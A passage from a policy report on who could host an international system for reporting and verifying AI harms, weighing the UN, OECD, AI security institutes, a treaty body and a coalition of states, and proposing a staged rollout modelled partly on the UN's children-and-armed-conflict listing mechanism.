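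The company's own records may then be the best evidence. The inspectors supervising a corrective plan could check when managers approved the money for a repair. The list probably caused the repair if engineers had asked for the money twice and got it only the day after the draft entry arrived, but probably not if managers had approved the money a month before the draft arrived.

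## Choosing who runs the system and what powers it has

No existing organisation could run the whole reporting system for AI harms, but several could run part of it. Governments therefore have to decide who does each job and what powers to grant. The table lists the six jobs.

| Job | What the host needs |
|---|---|
| Receive reports | Secure channels, and national authorities that agree to forward what companies tell them |
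| Demand evidence | A law that binds both developers and deployers |
| Verify harms | Engineers, doctors, interviewers and its own computing power |
| Publish findings | The right to publish without anyone's consent, and protection from lawsuits |
| Negotiate corrective plans | Something to offer in return, such as removal from a list |
| Refer cases | Agreements with regulators and prosecutors, who can impose penalties |

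The power to demand evidence is the hardest to get. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises the conclusions of experts from 12 countries who discussed the problem in London in December 2025. Transparency rules depend on regulators being able to understand what developers disclose and having the legal authority to act on it, which is rarely the case. Contracts also tend to stop developers and deployers from seeing each other's data, so a law that covered only developers would leave much of the evidence unavailable.

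Protection from lawsuits is easy to overlook. The UN can accuse an army of killing children without facing a defamation claim, because governments recognise its legal immunity. A charity that published similar findings about a rich AI company might spend its whole budget on lawyers. But immunity works only where the authorities respect it. In its 2026 annual report, the UN was still asking the Houthis in Yemen to release UN staff they had detained.

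### Where the UN mechanism gets its power

The UN mechanism has a mandate from the Security Council and staff in the countries it monitors, and the Council can back it with sanctions. A listed government can also lose its place in UN peacekeeping. According to a United Nations transcript, Poland told the Council that a 2015 resolution bars states from peacekeeping if the UN repeatedly lists them for violations against children or for sexual violence. Poland called for the UN to apply the rule consistently, which suggests that it does not always do so.

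The Council can also hold the mechanism back. Any member can block a conclusion in its Working Group. In 2025 the group began negotiating conclusions on Burkina Faso and Mali but finished neither. Security Council Report says American opposition to wording on gender apparently prolonged some of that year's talks. It also notes that three of the Council's members in 2026, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Somalia, are on the children and armed conflict agenda. They know how action plans work in practice, but they may be sensitive to criticism.

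A Security Council mandate for AI would be even harder to get, because the United States and China can each veto a resolution and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

### How the budget cuts affected monitoring

In October 2025 the Secretary-General told every peacekeeping mission to save 15% of its annual budget. UN News reported that the missions would lose about 25% of their uniformed and civilian staff because they had so little time to make the savings. Saving 15% of a year's budget in the last seven months means cutting monthly spending by about a quarter. Euronews (2025) reported that more than 60 UN offices, agencies and operations also faced job cuts of 20%.

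The head of police for the UN mission in the Congo told the Council that the savings plan had cut police deployment to roughly half the authorised strength, according to a UN meeting summary. Child protection monitors are separate from these officers, but they may find it harder to reach witnesses in areas that nobody patrols.

The cuts also contributed to the loss of verification capacity described earlier. Participants in a January workshop reported fewer staff, less contact with vulnerable children, and damage to monitoring and reporting, according to Watchlist on Children and Armed Conflict's *Report of the Annual Policy Workshop on Children and Armed Conflict* (2026). None of these documents estimates how many cases the UN missed as a result, so the size of the effect is unknown.

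Compulsory contributions did not prevent the shortage. *UN’s ‘Responsibility To Deliver’ Will Not Waver* (Mishra, 2026) reports the UN's position that every member is legally obliged to pay its assessed share. But *Opting Out*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the US administration signalled in its 2026 budget that it did not intend to pay its share of the UN's regular budget.

Vanessa Frazier, the Special Representative since October 2025, asked the Council for "predictable, flexible, and multi-year funding" for the mechanism. In *Security Council Open Debate on Children and Armed Conflict*, she also urged the UN to hand over child protection work properly when a mission closes. An AI body could face the same problem if all its investigators worked in one government's institute, because a new minister could close it. The body should spread its staff across several countries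 and keep copies of its records in more than one of them.

### The candidates

The table compares five possible hosts. The first three already exist. The ratings are a judgement based on their mandates.

| Host | Legal basis | Access to company evidence | Independence | Speed | Membership | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | General Assembly resolution | None | Experts serve in a personal capacity | Slow: yearly reports and meetings | All UN members | Existing UN resources and donations |
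| OECD | Founding treaty, but no binding AI rules | Whatever companies volunteer | Member governments decide, normally by consensus | Fast for a form, slow for new powers | 38 countries, including the US but not China | Members' shares and donations |
| Network of AI security institutes | Cooperation agreement | Voluntary, through each institute | Weak: governments run the institutes | Fast for technical work | Ten founding members, including the US but not China | Each government pays for its own |
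| New treaty body | Treaty | Potentially strong | Potentially strong | Years | Countries that ratify | Compulsory shares |
| Coalition of willing states | Members' own laws and a joint agreement | Strong in some members, such as the EU | Depends on its rules | Perhaps two years | Any country that accepts the terms | Members' shares |

The General Assembly created the UN panel and dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The panel's forty experts summarise existing research on AI's opportunities and risks. The dialogue brings governments, companies and others together once a year. Neither covers military AI or can investigate an incident. Their strength is that every country has a place in the dialogue, including those that only import AI. The panel and dialogue could review the yearly totals and point out which countries' harms are missing.

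The OECD is the obvious body to host a common reporting form, because it has already published a reporting framework and runs a public incident monitor. It also has experience with negotiation. Governments that follow its guidelines for multinational companies must set up a national contact point, which takes complaints about a company's conduct and offers mediation. Companies can refuse to take part, so this would be a weak basis for corrective plans, but it shows that negotiation is possible without a list.

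The network of security institutes has the best technical skills of the existing candidates. It began in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested models together, but they can't compel a company to hand over logs unless national law allows it. They may also have a conflict of interest. The UK institute, for example, ran the test that led to the Mythos 5 incident. An institute should never lead the investigation of its own test.

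A treaty body could have the strongest powers, and the Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent. In 2017 Russian vetoes in the Security Council ended a joint investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The following June, the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let their own organisation, the OPCW, identify the perpetrators. But governments took more than a decade to negotiate that convention. The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI in 2024, but it provides for a conference of its members and no inspectors.

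A coalition of countries is the most promising body to run verification, because it could start with the legal powers its members already have. Its main weakness is legitimacy. If a few rich countries investigated mostly American and Chinese companies, the US and Chinese governments could dismiss the findings as protectionism. The coalition should therefore include countries that import most of their AI and give them an equal vote.

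### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four safeguards for AI, to form a "Manchester Compact". Two concern reporting. Developers should be open about known risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The other two are human control, and using AI for good while keeping it away from bad actors. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

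In 2027, Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. According to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026), Burnham will host its summit in Manchester that November. The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement because the United States, China and the EU all belong to it. But it has no permanent staff to run a reporting system, and its declarations are not legally binding.

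The proposal leaves out most of what a designer would need, including who would receive the reports, how quickly companies would have to send them, and what would happen if a company refused. The independent checks would cover how developers manage risk, not what happened to a particular patient or customer, so a company could pass one while leaving a death out of its reports.

Britain has also decided to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids writing rules that Britain might soon have to change, but it means Britain will be asking other countries to accept duties it has not imposed at home. Similarly, its cybersecurity bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the government has promised only to review whether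 to cover its own services. It made that promise after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham suspected AI tools had made possible.

The compact could still be useful if negotiators added a common reporting form, a named organisation to receive it, and a promise by each government to preserve evidence when another government asks.

### What Washington and Beijing want

The United States and China are likely to prefer different hosts. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN panel. Later that year it accepted outside auditors in an accord with AI companies, but as a voluntary arrangement between the companies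 and the White House. Washington would probably accept an OECD form or joint technical work more readily than a UN inspector.

China wants the UN to be the main forum for AI governance, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. The World Internet Conference study calls for countries to coordinate verification, incident reporting and incident response. Its contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as European researchers, but it states that it does not represent any country's position. Supporting coordination is also much easier than letting foreign investigators read a Chinese company's logs.

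These preferences leave room for a modest agreement. The OECD could maintain the form, and the UN dialogue could adopt the same questions. China could then report through the UN and the United States through the OECD, and their records would be comparable even if neither accepted the other's preferred host.

### How a coalition could get evidence

If the American and Chinese governments stay out, a coalition could still pressure their companies, because the companies want to sell in its members' markets. Suppose a developer makes $30 million a year in profit in each of ten countries, and expects opening its records to cost $100 million a year in staff time, legal fees and lost secrets. If one country demands access, the developer is better off leaving that market. If four demand it together, leaving would lose the developer $120 million a year, so it is better off complying. If its own government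 threatened a penalty worth another $150 million for handing over evidence, the coalition would need nine countries.

The coalition could make access for investigators a condition of market entry. For example, a company that wanted to sell AI for hospitals would have to keep its logs for a set period and give them to investigators after a serious incident. Members would have to apply the rule to their own companies too, or it would look like a trade barrier. The rule would do little about open-weight models themselves, but it would still bind a company that built a hospital product on one.

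**Procurement** is quicker because a public buyer can often add a clause to its next contract without waiting for a new law. The clause could require the supplier to preserve evidence, let investigators question its engineers, and get the same promises from the developer of any model it uses. But a contract with a public hospital does not give anyone access to evidence about a private chatbot.

The third method is **mutual recognition** of national investigations. In aviation, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. An AI coalition could work the same way. The country where people were hurt would investigate, the developer's home country could send an expert, and the other members would accept the findings if the investigators had met a common standard. The United States or China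 could then take part in one case without joining the coalition.

This would let other members benefit from the EU's powers to demand documents and data. But Article 78 of the EU's AI Act allows confidential information to be shared with foreign regulators only if they have a confidentiality agreement with the EU, and it does not mention international bodies. Unless the EU changed this rule, the coalition might have to pass evidence between national regulators and give its central office only the findings.

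Recognition also needs limits, because a member might clear a company it hoped to attract or blame a foreign developer for a local hospital's mistake. Before accepting a result, any other member should be able to ask for a second team to review the evidence.

### Building it in stages

Governments don't have to agree on all of these powers at once. They could build the system in four stages.

| Stage | Decision governments must make | Who could run it | When to move on |
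|---|---|---|---|
| Common form | Which events to report, and who stores the reports | OECD, with the UN dialogue using the same form | Separate teams classify the same incidents alike |
| Joint verification | Which laws provide the evidence, and whose findings the others accept | Coalition, with technical help from the security institutes | Companies supply evidence on time, and second teams usually confirm the findings |
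| Published findings | Who can publish without a government's consent | Small coalition office with legal immunity | Few findings need serious correction |
| Named parties | Who decides, by what vote and under which criteria | Independent panel | Final stage |

The form should come first because the later stages depend on it. Gomez and colleagues describe how rules for escalating an incident depend on shared definitions, which in turn depend on data that somebody holds. Hospitals will often leave the answer blank if they are asked which version of a model was running, so the form should have one part for the deployer and another for the developer, with a shared case number. The Manchester summit would be a reasonable deadline for agreeing on the form.

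Two teams testing the form can often agree by chance. If each team classified a random 20% of incidents as serious, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of cases. Agreement on 84% of cases would be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which statisticians call a kappa of 0.5. The governments might ask for a kappa of at least 0.8, which here would mean agreeing on about 94% of cases.

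Joint verification could begin with perhaps 20 cases that members choose together, including some that companies did not report. Investigators should record how long each company took to supply evidence and what it withheld. If half the requests for evidence fail, governments need stronger laws before they move to the next stage.

Publication is likely to cause the first serious political fight, because a minister may be willing to share a confidential finding but want to approve the public version. The agreement should allow a government to remove dangerous technical details, but not the fact that the harm happened or which company was involved. It should also guarantee several years' funding before the first publication, so that a member cannot respond to an unwelcome finding by cutting the budget.

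### The case for stopping before naming

There is a good case for building only the first three stages. A published finding can already identify the product, warn its customers and explain what each company did. A list would also require criteria, notices, replies, corrective plans and years of monitoring, which is a lot of work for what might be three or four companies.

Naming developers could also deprive the system of evidence. A government that expects its leading developer to appear on the list may refuse to join, or tell the company not to cooperate. The American workplace safety press releases described earlier suggest that publicity can work without a list.

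The strongest argument for going further is that some companies will ignore the findings. Without a list, the body has little to offer a company in return for a corrective plan and must rely on a regulator or customer to act. This matters most when the company's own government is protecting it.

The founding agreement should therefore commit members to the first three stages and set a date, perhaps three years after the first published finding, for a vote on the fourth. By then members would have some evidence of how companies respond to findings. If companies had fixed 19 of 20 verified faults on time, national regulators could probably deal with the remaining one. If eight were still unfixed after clear warnings, naming would be much easier to justify. A two-thirds majority should be enough to approve the fourth stage, because a consensus rule would let the home government of a company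 that had ignored the findings block the list.
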